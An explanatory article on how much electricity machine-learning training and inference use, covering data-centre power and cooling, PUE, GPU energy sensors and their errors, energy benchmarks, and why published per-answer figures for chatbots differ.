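# Energy consumption of machine-learning training and deployment: why it is growing and how it is measured

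## What uses electricity when a model is trained and run?

Machine learning is a way of making software. A computer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model does a task well on example data. Running the finished model to get an output, such as an answer to a question or a subtitle for a video, is called inference. Training and inference both consist of enormous amounts of simple arithmetic. The electricity used for this arithmetic becomes heat, which other machinery has to remove. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) identifies large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, as the fastest-growing source of AI's energy demand.

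### Power and energy

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy, and equals one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time. Electrical energy is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. For example, a 40-watt bulb left on for five hours uses 200 Wh (US Energy Information Administration, *Measuring electricity*). A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills, is 3.6 million joules (Lehigh University, *Electricity, Energy Quantities, and Power Units*). A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours. The research group Epoch AI puts the average American household's electricity use at 10,500 kWh a year, so one terawatt-hour would supply roughly 95,000 households for a year.

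Descriptions of data centres, the buildings that house the computers, tend to give power rather than energy. The International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts a conventional data centre at 10 to 25 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) and a large AI-focused one at 100 MW or more. A site that drew 100 MW continuously for a year would use 0.88 TWh. Real sites generally use less, because the megawatt figure is a capacity and the actual load varies below it.

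### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity normally enters a large data centre through a substation beside the buildings. Some operators also generate their own with gas turbines, often because the grid connection is not ready. Batteries and backup generators, usually diesel, cover interruptions, though the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* notes that the generators rarely run. Inside, equipment steps the voltage down and converts alternating current to the low-voltage direct current that chips need. Each conversion loses some energy as heat.

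The current then reaches the servers, which are computers mounted in cabinets called racks. Most of the arithmetic takes place in accelerators, chips built to do many calculations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Each server also has ordinary processors (CPUs) that prepare data and assign work, memory that holds the model's parameters close to the accelerators, and network links to other servers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an Nvidia rack, a little over two metres tall, that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in a data centre without AI commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

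Fans and air conditioning cannot remove heat at that density fast enough. In modern AI data centres, a liquid coolant absorbs heat as it runs through metal plates on the chips, then passes it to water, which carries it to a chiller outside. The chiller, in effect a large refrigerator, expels the heat either through a tower in which water evaporates or by drawing air over its coils. The pumps, fans and chillers all use electricity.

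Epoch AI estimates that in a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load, the rest of the server draws 53 watts for every 100 watts the GPUs draw. Switches and other computing equipment outside the servers add about 21 watts, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add about 70. The GPUs therefore use 41% of the 244-watt total. The estimate relies largely on manufacturers' specifications, so a real site may differ, but its share for whole servers (63%) is close to the IEA's average of about 60% for modern data centres of all kinds. Cooling's share varies much more, from about 7% of a site's electricity in efficient, very large data centres to over 30% in less efficient corporate ones, according to the IEA.

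Operators express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The measure dates from 2006, according to IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness*, and its theoretical minimum is 1.0, at which all the energy would go to computing. If the computers use 100 kWh and the PUE is 1.2, the whole site uses 120 kWh. The extra 20 kWh go to cooling, fans, pumps and power distribution losses, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*.

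Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an industry average PUE of 1.52, or 1.36 when facilities are weighted by size. Google reports 1.09 across its own data centres for 2025. Computing that uses 100 kWh would therefore take 152 kWh in total at the average facility and 109 kWh at Google's. These figures are annual averages, whereas the split above used a PUE of 1.4 at peak load. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI expects peak values to be slightly higher than annual ones because hot days demand more cooling. Multiplying a year's computing energy by a peak PUE would therefore overestimate the total.

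### The stages of a model's life

Developers begin with experiments. They train trial models to compare designs and data, generate training text with existing models, and abandon much of what they try. This stage consists of many separate jobs, in which the hardware does the same kinds of work as in later stages. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computation at this stage as on the runs that produce released models.

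The final training run, including the post-training that refines the model's behaviour, produces the version that people use. Language models train on text, which software splits into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. (OpenAI's tokens average three quarters of an English word.) At each step, the accelerators compute the model's predictions for a batch of examples (the forward pass), work back through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjust the parameters slightly. A large run spreads this work over many thousands of chips, which have to exchange results as they go. Because the chips compute and pause together, their power use is uneven. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes repeated swings of more than half of rated server capacity within a second.

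Post-training often includes a lot of inference. The model produces trial answers, software scores them, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, notes that the speed of this stage depends partly on how quickly finished answers reach the trainer. Because post-training can include so much inference, the terms "training" and "inference" describe stages more clearly than they describe what a chip is doing at a given moment.

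After a model is released, operators use it for inference on users' requests. The accelerators process the tokens of a request together, then generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, which tends to take longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore process many requests at once, so that one fetch serves all of them. The batch size is the number of requests an accelerator processes together or, in training, the number of examples in a step.

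Retraining means training a model again after release, in whole or in part, to keep it current or improve it. The hardware again runs forward and backward passes, and the work can range from a short adjustment to a run as long as the original training.

### Operations and utilisation

This work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions. Each parameter in a language model takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so inference needs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training needs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those are counted. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, uses these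 rules but adds a term for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. That term grows with the length of the text, and it was about 2% of the total in the main training phase of the Beam model.

Chips do not sustain their advertised speed. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, multiply tokens per second by FLOP per token, then divide by the chip's peak FLOP per second. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% common in training and assumes a rough 10% for inference, where fetching data from memory slows the arithmetic. Training utilisation can be lower even on newer hardware. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady running on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts.

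Utilisation figures can mislead in two ways. First, the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software reports is only the fraction of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. On the AMD chip that Enskat and Wiesner tested, it was 100% at every batch size, including one at which the chip achieved about 1% of its peak speed. Second, a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones, so the same job can have a utilisation of 40% or 20% depending on which peak is used.

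### From operations to watt-hours

With these terms, one identity links computation to electricity:

energy = operations ÷ operations per second achieved × power per chip with its share of the server × PUE

The division gives the number of seconds one chip would have to work. Multiplying by the chip's power in watts gives joules, and PUE adds the building's overhead. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, builds its estimates the same way. The number of chips appears twice in its calculation because adding chips raises the power and shortens the run. These effects cancel, so doubling the chips leaves the energy unchanged if utilisation holds up, which it may not in very large clusters.

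In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much energy GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, used to produce one answer. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so Epoch assumed 100 billion active parameters and an answer of 500 tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that answer requires 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, which takes an H100 chip about one second at 10% of its peak speed. Epoch assumed a maximum power of 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of the server and the building, and an average draw of 70% of that maximum. The result is 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh. The 1,500 watts already include the building's overhead, so multiplying by PUE would count the cooling twice.

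Training energy can be estimated the same way, using 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training a hypothetical model, also with 100 billion active parameters, on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 4.2 million chip-hours, and at the full 1,500 watts per chip the run would use 6.3 million kWh.

Power is the term in the identity that people most often take from a data sheet. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of an H100 server, and then by PUE. This is a reasonable way to find a cluster's peak demand, which is its purpose there, but a poor guide to energy use over time. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days and found that the chips used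 41.6% of the energy their ratings would imply.

### Why idle and waiting chips draw power

Chips can waste a lot of electricity even when their average draw is low. An idle chip still powers its voltage regulators, memory and links to other chips, and operators rarely switch these off. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) therefore models a cluster's power as a fixed idle amount plus an amount proportional to its workload.

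The fixed part of a GPU's power draw can be large. Enskat and Wiesner ran training jobs on six kinds of GPU. The chips reached about 1% of their peak speed at a batch size of 1, and 28 to 44% at a batch size of 128, but the smaller batch still drew around 60% as much power. On those figures, each useful operation took more than ten times as much energy in the small batch.

An idle chip also draws much more power with a program loaded than when empty. Lei and colleagues show that an Nvidia L40S GPU drew about 110 watts while doing almost nothing during a job, then about 35 watts once the program ended. The chip's clock often keeps running fast during these idle periods. The researchers suggest this is likely because manufacturers tune chips to respond quickly when work resumes. But the power did not drop even after a pause of 2,048 seconds, when a quick restart hardly justifies the extra energy.

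Across the cluster's longer jobs, such waiting took up about a fifth of running time and 10.7% of the energy. Pauses in training and other jobs often followed data transfers. Waiting used 6% of the energy in training jobs and 48% in jobs that answered live requests, because requests arrive unevenly and the model has to stay loaded in between. A university cluster is probably not typical of a commercial service. When Lei and colleagues replayed request patterns derived from commercial services on their own chips, the share ranged from 7 to 65%. In one test, concentrating the requests on fewer chips cut energy use to 56% of its former level but made responses much slower.

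The energy calculation has to account for time that chips spend waiting. The cleanest way is to average both speed and power over the whole period the chips were in service, including the waiting time. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) doesn't show this waste because it counts all electricity that reaches a server as useful. *From Chips to Grids*, by the European think tank interface, criticizes monitoring in Europe on these grounds, since a cluster can have a good PUE while much of its hardware is underused.

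### Per task, per model and for the whole sector

Published figures cover energy per task, per model and for the whole sector, and these quantities differ greatly in size. Energy per task is the electricity used to produce one output, such as an answer or an image. A short text answer uses between a fraction of a watt-hour and a few watt-hours. Energy per model is the electricity a developer uses to produce a model, often millions of kilowatt-hours or more, and the figure depends heavily on whether it includes experiments. Energy for the whole sector covers all models and tasks over a year and is measured in terawatt-hours. It is usually compared with the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates all data centres used in 2025, for AI and everything else.

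Converting one kind of energy figure into another requires information that is often missing. Calculating a sector total from energy per task requires the number of tasks of each kind, for which the IEA finds no comprehensive statistics, as well as the energy used in development. Assigning each answer a share of the training energy requires knowing how many answers the model will give before its developer retires it. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a reply to a 100-word message includes such a share, while Epoch's figure of 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o does not. The two figures do not contradict each other because they have different measurement boundaries (the list of equipment and activities whose energy a figure includes).

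The IEA reports that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year.

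## How is the energy of a training run or a response measured?

Every figure for AI's electricity use is based on a meter reading or an estimate. Meters can sit at several points between the chip and the grid connection. A sensor on the chip can isolate the energy used by one job but misses the rest of the server. A meter on the building's supply measures the whole building's use but cannot separate one job from another.

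### Sensors on the chip

Most published measurements come from sensors on Nvidia's GPUs. On all but older and cheaper cards, the incoming current passes through a small resistor, and the voltage across it shows how much current is flowing. Software gets the readings through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML) or nvidia-smi, a command-line program that uses NVML. The readings cover the whole card, including its memory, but nothing else in the server. AMD offers a similar interface for its GPUs, according to *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025).

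Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the power readings on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. For cards they had in hand, they also placed an external meter between the power supply and the card and recorded it 5,000 times a second. Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5 watts, but the researchers found an error of about 5%, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. On any one card, the error is almost perfectly proportional to the power drawn, so the sensor is reliable for comparing two programs on the same card. It is less reliable for comparing two cards, because one may read high and the other low.

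The timing of the sensor's readings causes larger errors. The A100, an older data-centre GPU, updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averages only 25 milliseconds of activity, so the sensor misses the other 75%. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, and its default reading is an average over the past second, which smooths out shorter changes in power. In one test, an A100 ran the same piece of code four times in a third of a second, and the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

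When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary workloads once each and used the raw readings, the energy figures were off by 39% on average. They then repeated each workload many times, discarded the earliest readings, and ran four separate trials. On the A100, they also added short pauses so that the sensor's 25-millisecond window fell on different parts of the work. The average error dropped to 5%, about the calibration error of the cards themselves. Of seven earlier studies the team reviewed, five named the measurement tool but gave no details of how it was used.

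Many data-centre GPUs also have a counter that keeps a running total of the energy they have used, in millijoules. Subtracting the total at the start of a job from the total at the end gives the job's energy without adding up power samples. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used this counter because power readings averaged over a second are too coarse to measure short jobs. *MelT* (2026) found that, over long runs of repeated work, the counter's total and the energy calculated from power samples agreed to within 1%. Both figures probably depend on the same resistor, though, so their agreement does not rule out a calibration error.

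It is less clear how the counter behaves during short bursts. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) warns that the 75% gap affects the counter too, but the tests behind that warning covered only power readings. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) treats the counter as exact. Comparing the counter with an external meter would settle the question. Until then, it is safest to measure a steady load lasting several seconds, because a sensor that samples only a quarter of it still gets the right average.

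Most workstation and consumer graphics cards, which many university groups own, lack the energy counter. On these cards, the software behind *Minibatch persistency* samples power instead, and it records which method it used. It also rejects readings of zero, because a counter that failed without raising an error would make a run appear to have used no energy.

### From the processor to the building

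Intel's processors have their own energy counters, which software reads through the Running Average Power Limit (RAPL) interface. They cover the processor and, on many servers, its memory. Reading them usually requires administrator rights. *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025) describes supercomputers that also have counters for each whole server, which update every 100 milliseconds and which ordinary users can read. Most other servers report their total power through a management interface (IPMI). It updates slowly, so it measures average power well but the energy of a single job less precisely.

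Researchers often measure only the GPUs' energy use and scale it up to estimate the whole system's. These estimates can be far off. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used GPU readings to predict the energy of the whole system for 12 language models, and the average error ranged from 28.5% to 44.2% depending on the model. When several GPUs share a model, the rest of the system does a varying amount of work to coordinate them, which GPU readings do not capture.

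A meter at the wall socket, or in the power strip that feeds a rack, also measures the energy used by fans and lost in the server's power supply. Energy used by equipment that many servers share is harder to assign to any one of them. Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) point out in *MLPerf Power* that network switches often report little about their power, and that cloud companies may not want to reveal how their networks are laid out. Readings also depend on how a server is cooled. An air-cooled server's reading includes its fans, whereas the building does most of the cooling for a liquid-cooled server, so the two readings may differ even if the total energy is the same.

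A meter on the building's supply includes all of this, but someone then has to divide the total among the jobs. Only the operator has the records to do that well, as Google did when it published an energy figure for its Gemini assistant.

Training runs are in some ways easier to measure than single answers. A run lasts for days or months, so gaps in sampling matter little, and the calibration errors of thousands of GPUs may partly cancel, though Yang and colleagues caution that they may not. Measuring all the hardware is difficult, however. Conventional meters are impractical on clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, so Tschand and colleagues combine readings from counters inside the servers with estimates for the switches. When a developer has published no readings, outsiders have to estimate a run's energy from the amount of computation it used.

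### Zeus and CodeCarbon

Researchers usually read these sensors through software such as Zeus, a library that lets a program measure the energy used by a chosen section of its own code. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) use Zeus to measure GPU energy in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*.

CodeCarbon covers more of the computer. At short intervals it reads the power of the GPU and the processor, multiplies each reading by the length of the interval, and adds up the results. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) gives its formula:

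energy = (GPU energy + processor energy + estimated memory energy) × PUE

CodeCarbon estimates the memory term rather than measuring it. It can also report energy for either the whole machine or only the share it attributes to one program. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) uses the second setting. Two CodeCarbon figures can therefore have different measurement boundaries, so a paper needs to state which setting it used as well as naming the tool.

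*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compared CodeCarbon's estimates with readings from a plug-in energy meter, recorded by a camera. The test computer had one Nvidia RTX 4090 and ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models. CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models well, but its estimates were consistently 20 to 30% too low. It doesn't count power supply losses or the energy used by cooling and peripheral devices. For image classifiers that ran only on the CPU, the errors were usually more than ten times as large as on the GPU. In the worst case, CodeCarbon was off by 5,225 joules per thousand images on the CPU, compared with 12 joules on the GPU.

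CodeCarbon's rankings are more reliable than its totals because the shortfall was so consistent. But Fischer tested only one desktop computer, so adding 25% to a reading from a data-centre server would be a guess.

### A measurement step by step

Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*, measured how much energy four small language models used to write text on an A100. Their procedure was roughly this:

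1. Load the model on a GPU that no other job is using, and run it twice so that clock speed and temperature settle.
2. Have the model process the prompt, then wait 20 milliseconds.
3. Read the GPU's energy counter.
4. Generate 200 tokens, which takes about two seconds or more, long enough for the counter to update many times.
5. Read the counter again and subtract the first reading.
6. Divide the difference by 200 to get joules per token.
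7. Repeat the whole measurement ten times and report the average and the spread.

The smallest model, OPT-1.3B, used 1.6 joules per token after a 128-token prompt. Over 200 tokens that is about 319 joules in 2.2 seconds, or an average of 147 watts.

Some researchers would then subtract the chip's idle power. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* does this, using 76.7 watts for its A100. If the chip in the OPT-1.3B test idled at the same level, the subtraction would remove 166 joules, more than half of the reading. The smaller figure is useful for comparing two versions of a program, but it is misleading as an electricity total because it leaves out idle power that someone still pays for.

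The reported figure also depends on what the energy is divided by. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran a small model on an H200 GPU in batches of 16 requests, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. When they lengthened the answers from 10 tokens to 512, energy per token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, while energy for the whole batch rose from 1,190 joules to 5,930.

Reading the prompts takes a fixed amount of energy, and each further token adds a little more. If the relationship is linear, as they assume, those two readings imply a fixed energy use of about 1,100 joules for the batch, plus 9.4 joules for each step that adds one token to all 16 answers. Longer answers spread the fixed energy use over more tokens, so the model looks more efficient per token even when it uses five times the electricity. Energy per request shows the increase, from 74 to 371 joules. The A100 measurements left out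 the prompt, so their joules per token are not comparable with these.

### What the main benchmarks compare

A benchmark fixes the task and the measurement method so that results from different models or machines are comparable. The main energy benchmarks fix different things, so a result from one often cannot substitute for a result from another.

ML.ENERGY imitates a busy commercial service. It runs each language model in vLLM, software that companies use to serve models, and submits a large set of realistic requests. vLLM begins new requests while others are still in progress, so no request has an energy reading of its own. Chung and colleagues therefore use only the steady period in which the batch is full:

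energy per answer = (GPU energy in the steady period ÷ tokens generated in that period) × average tokens per answer

The measurement excludes the start and end of the test, when the batch is partly empty and each token takes more energy. The benchmark repeats the test at many batch sizes and can then identify the setting that uses the least energy while meeting a given speed requirement. Its 2025 edition covered 40 models, including image and video generators, on A100 and H100 chips.

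ML.ENERGY is useful for comparing models on the same GPU, or different settings of one model. It measures only the GPU's energy, and only at full load. Real services have quiet periods, when idle chips still draw power, so ML.ENERGY's results are closer to a minimum than to an average.

AI Energy Score, from the AI company Hugging Face, sets the batch size at 1 for every model. This simple condition makes it easy to compare many models across a broad range of tasks. But as Chung and colleagues point out, commercial services rarely run models this way. In A100 tests by Chkir and colleagues, batching cut energy per token by up to 87%.

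The ranking of models by energy use can also change with batch size. Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini, yet in ML.ENERGY's tests it could use less energy at large batch sizes. Mini needs three times as much memory to keep track of the text in progress, so fewer requests fit on the chip. A ranking at batch size 1 is therefore a poor guide for a company with thousands of users, though it is a fair one for someone who runs a model alone on their own machine.

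*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines GPU readings, RAPL readings for the processor and memory, and readings for the whole server or rack. It labels each power sample according to whether the model was processing the prompt or generating the answer, then totals the energy for each stage. The benchmark varies batch size, prompt length, number format and the way a model is split across chips, and it handles models of up to 405 billion parameters, including those that need several servers.

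This makes it suitable for an operator who wants to know how much energy a particular model will use on their hardware. However, some of the energy could be attributed to the wrong stage, because the default power reading on an H100 is an average over one second and the model may process a short prompt in much less time.

MLPerf Power, a benchmark developed by more than 20 organisations, is mainly for comparing hardware. Each system runs standard tasks under common rules, which normally require a certified external meter to measure the power used by the whole system. Tschand and colleagues report 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, ranging from microcontrollers that use microwatts to training clusters. In one set of training results, using 64 times as many accelerators cut training time by 93% but raised energy use 3.8-fold.

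The benchmark's readings come closest to a server's actual power draw, but few people can produce them because the meter requires physical access to the machine. Each task includes only a few models, sometimes one, so the benchmark is little help in choosing between models. It does not yet include cooling outside the server. Training results with power readings cover only systems that draw up to about 500 kilowatts, whereas Tschand and colleagues estimate that the largest systems with speed results alone draw about 10 megawatts.

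### Estimating energy without a meter

The simplest estimate multiplies a chip's rated power by the time it runs. Chung and colleagues found that this nearly always overstated GPU energy, by up to a factor of 4.1, because a chip waiting for data from memory draws much less power than its rating. Fischer compared the same kind of estimate with wall-meter readings and found errors from −40% to +40%. The estimate was too high for small models and too low for large ones, since the meter also measured the rest of the computer.

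Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) describe a more detailed method for H100 chips in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*. They count the operations a request needs and the bits it moves to and from memory, then assign 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to each operation and 11.68 picojoules to each bit moved. Correction factors account for inefficient use of memory.

The method accounts for processing the prompt and generating the answer separately. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, but it generates the answer one token at a time and compares each new token with the prompt and everything generated so far. A 500-token prompt with a 500-token answer requires about 375,000 of these comparisons. With a 1,000-token answer, the same prompt requires about a million, so this part of the energy grows faster than the length of the answer.

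For a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the estimates differed from measured values as follows:

| Model size (billion parameters) | Estimated Wh | Measured Wh | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0118 | 0.0093 | +27% |
| 24 | 0.0324 | 0.0263 | +23% |
| 70 | 0.1707 | 0.1792 | −5% |
| 72 | 0.1707 | 0.2333 | −27% |

Users of the method should probably expect larger errors than these, because the measurements come from the same study that Vartziotis and colleagues used to set the correction factors. The method gave the last two models the same estimate, although one used 30% more energy than the other.

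The method also uses the training figure of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for inference, where the usual figure is 2. For the smallest model, arithmetic therefore accounts for about 25 of the estimated 42 joules, rather than about 8. The correction factors can offset this discrepancy in the total, but they cannot correct the split between arithmetic and memory. The method seems adequate for a rough estimate of GPU energy on an H100, and its authors recommend recalibrating it for other chips or ways of batching requests.

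Even this much is impossible for a closed model whose size and hardware are secret. Users can still time its answers, and Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, investigated whether response time could be used to estimate energy use. They chose two models from the French company Mistral that are available both for download and as an online service. They ran the downloaded versions on six kinds of GPU and recorded time and power, intending to multiply that power by the online service's response time.

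For the larger model, the online service took about as long per token as the H100 and H200 chips, so the researchers concluded that an H100 was a reasonable stand-in for Mistral's hardware. They used response time only to choose the chip. Their final estimates multiply the number of tokens by the energy per token measured on their own H100. They had no readings from Mistral's servers, so the error of the estimates is unknown.

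Krupp and colleagues were able to test an estimate based on rated power on their own machines. The estimate assumed 90% of the rating and came out 16 to 43% below the readings from Carbontracker, a tool similar to CodeCarbon. They attribute the gap to power conversion and other losses on the cards, but some of the readings look too high for that. One A100 card is rated at 250 watts, yet its reading of 272 Wh in 2,525 seconds implies an average of 388 watts. Carbontracker may have added an allowance for building overhead, in which case the estimate was more accurate than it appears.

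Response time may help to narrow down the hardware, but it is weak evidence for how many watt-hours a response used. In two of the four models that Chkir and colleagues tested, energy per token rose by 17 to 18% as the prompt grew from 128 to 1,800 tokens, while the time per token hardly changed. A user also cannot tell from the response time how many other requests shared the chip, which can change the energy per response several times over.

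### From joules per token to watt-hours per answer

Where a good measurement of energy per token exists, multiplying it by the number of tokens in a response gives the energy of that response. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, applied the ML.ENERGY method to 46 models. One of them, Qwen 3 32B, used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation on a single Nvidia B200. Its answers averaged 627 tokens, so an average answer used about 95 joules.

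0.151 joules per token × 627 tokens = 95 joules

95 joules ÷ 3,600 joules per watt-hour = 0.026 Wh

This figure covers only the GPU's energy. Chung and colleagues attribute 50 to 70% of a data centre's power to accelerators, which would make the whole site's energy 0.038 to 0.053 Wh per answer. Epoch AI's lower share for GPUs, 41% at peak load, would make it 0.064 Wh. The GPU also handled up to 512 requests at once throughout the measurement, so a service with quieter hours would use more energy per answer.

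## Why do published figures for one chatbot answer differ so much?

The most commonly quoted figure for a ChatGPT answer, about 3 Wh, is more than a hundred times the 0.026 Wh of GPU energy in the Qwen 3 32B example. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each figure refers to and includes, rather than from calculation errors.

Published figures vary widely in their measurement boundary, meaning which energy uses they count. The narrowest common boundary includes only the accelerators while they are working. A wider one adds the rest of the server, machines waiting for requests, and the building's cooling and electrical losses. A few figures also include a share of the energy used to develop the model. Google's study is the best guide to how much the boundary matters because it gives both a narrow and a wide figure for the same service.

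### Google's measurement of Gemini

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported how much electricity Google used to answer text prompts in its Gemini assistant in May 2025. As Google employees, they had two things outside researchers lack: power readings from the machines and a count of the prompts. Their method was roughly this:

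1. List every model that serves the assistant, including the supporting models that classify, rank and route prompts.
2. Use job records to find which machines ran each model, and for how long.
3. Record the power each machine draws at its power supply, and the time it spends idle.
4. Add the building's overhead, using the PUE of each site.
5. Divide by the number of prompts over a day or longer.

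The formulas behind steps 3 and 4, summed over all machines and hours, are:

total energy = machine power × time assigned to the model × PUE

building overhead = machine power × time assigned to the model × (PUE − 1)

idle energy = idle power × idle time

active energy = total energy − building overhead − idle energy

The researchers then split the active energy between the accelerators and the processors and memory that support them, in proportion to the power each drew. They did the calculation for all of Google's data centres that serve Gemini, and again for the tenth that used the least energy per prompt:

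| Energy for the median text prompt (Wh) | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Building overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Google's headline figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is 2.4 times its narrow figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the accelerators at the most efficient sites and is meant to resemble a benchmark run on busy chips. Only part of the gap comes from counting more equipment. Accelerators across all the data centres used 1.4 times as much energy per prompt as those at the efficient sites, and adding everything outside the accelerators multiplies the result by a further 1.7.

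Idle machines used about 10% of Google's total. That is near the bottom of the 7 to 65% range that Lei and colleagues found when they replayed commercial request patterns, though the two teams may define idleness differently. Google moves models between machines as demand changes, which probably helps keep its idle share low.

The boundary excludes users' own devices, the public internet, data storage and training. It also excludes the data centre's internal network, which the researchers estimated to use negligible energy for a text prompt.

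### The other published figures

The 3 Wh figure comes from a 2023 paper by Alex de Vries. Epoch AI traced its assumptions to an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The assumed model had 175 billion parameters and ran on A100 servers drawing their maximum of 800 watts per GPU. The assumed prompts were 4,000 tokens long and the answers 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is far longer than most chatbot answers.

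Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh estimate for GPT-4o assumed 100 billion active parameters and an answer of 500 tokens. If energy rises in proportion to both, the differences in model size and answer length account for a factor of seven in the tenfold gap. A more efficient chip explains much of the rest. The gap would be wider if both figures covered the same equipment, because Epoch's includes the building's overhead and de Vries's covers only the server. Epoch chose its assumptions to err on the high side, and noted that other plausible ones would give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

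OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an "average query" in a June 2025 blog post, which Mytton quotes in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*. Altman did not explain what equipment the figure covers, how long the average answer is, or whether anyone measured it. BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* points out that it is also unclear whether the average covers one model or several. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months later without an energy figure, and outside estimates put its energy use per query at up to 8.6 times that of GPT-4.

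A figure often attributed to Microsoft is really an estimate by its researchers for other companies' models. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, took published speed tests of three downloadable models with more than 200 billion parameters, running on H100 servers. They then calculated:

energy per answer = server power × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens per second × PUE

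They repeated this for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE. The median was 0.31 Wh, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They assumed a median answer length of 300 tokens and a server that is always busy. For a whole service, they added 31% to cover quiet periods, spare machines and networking, which would bring the median to about 0.41 Wh.

In July 2025, the French company Mistral published a life-cycle study of its Mistral Large 2 model, carried out with the French environment agency ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4. According to a summary by Elsworth and colleagues, producing a 400-token answer emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumes 45 millilitres of water. Mistral gave no figure in watt-hours, and converting the carbon figure into electricity use is unreliable. The 1.14 grams would correspond to 3.3 Wh at 345 grams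 per kilowatt-hour, the average for the grids that supplied Google in 2024, but to 12 Wh at 94 grams, Google's figure after deducting its purchases of clean power. A life-cycle study normally also counts emissions from making the hardware, so part of the 1.14 grams may not come from running the model.

Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh, from July 2026, is the most recent of these figures and the only one that includes a share of development energy, though Ostrovsky doesn't say how large that share is. The reply takes roughly 100 trillion operations, about the same as in Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o, so development could account for much of the difference between the two figures.

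| Source | Wh per answer | What it describes | Energy counted | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries, 2023 | about 3 | GPT-3.5, estimated | Servers at maximum power | 2,000 |
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | 0.3 | GPT-4o, estimated | Servers and building | 500 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 0.34 | Average ChatGPT query | Not stated | Not stated |
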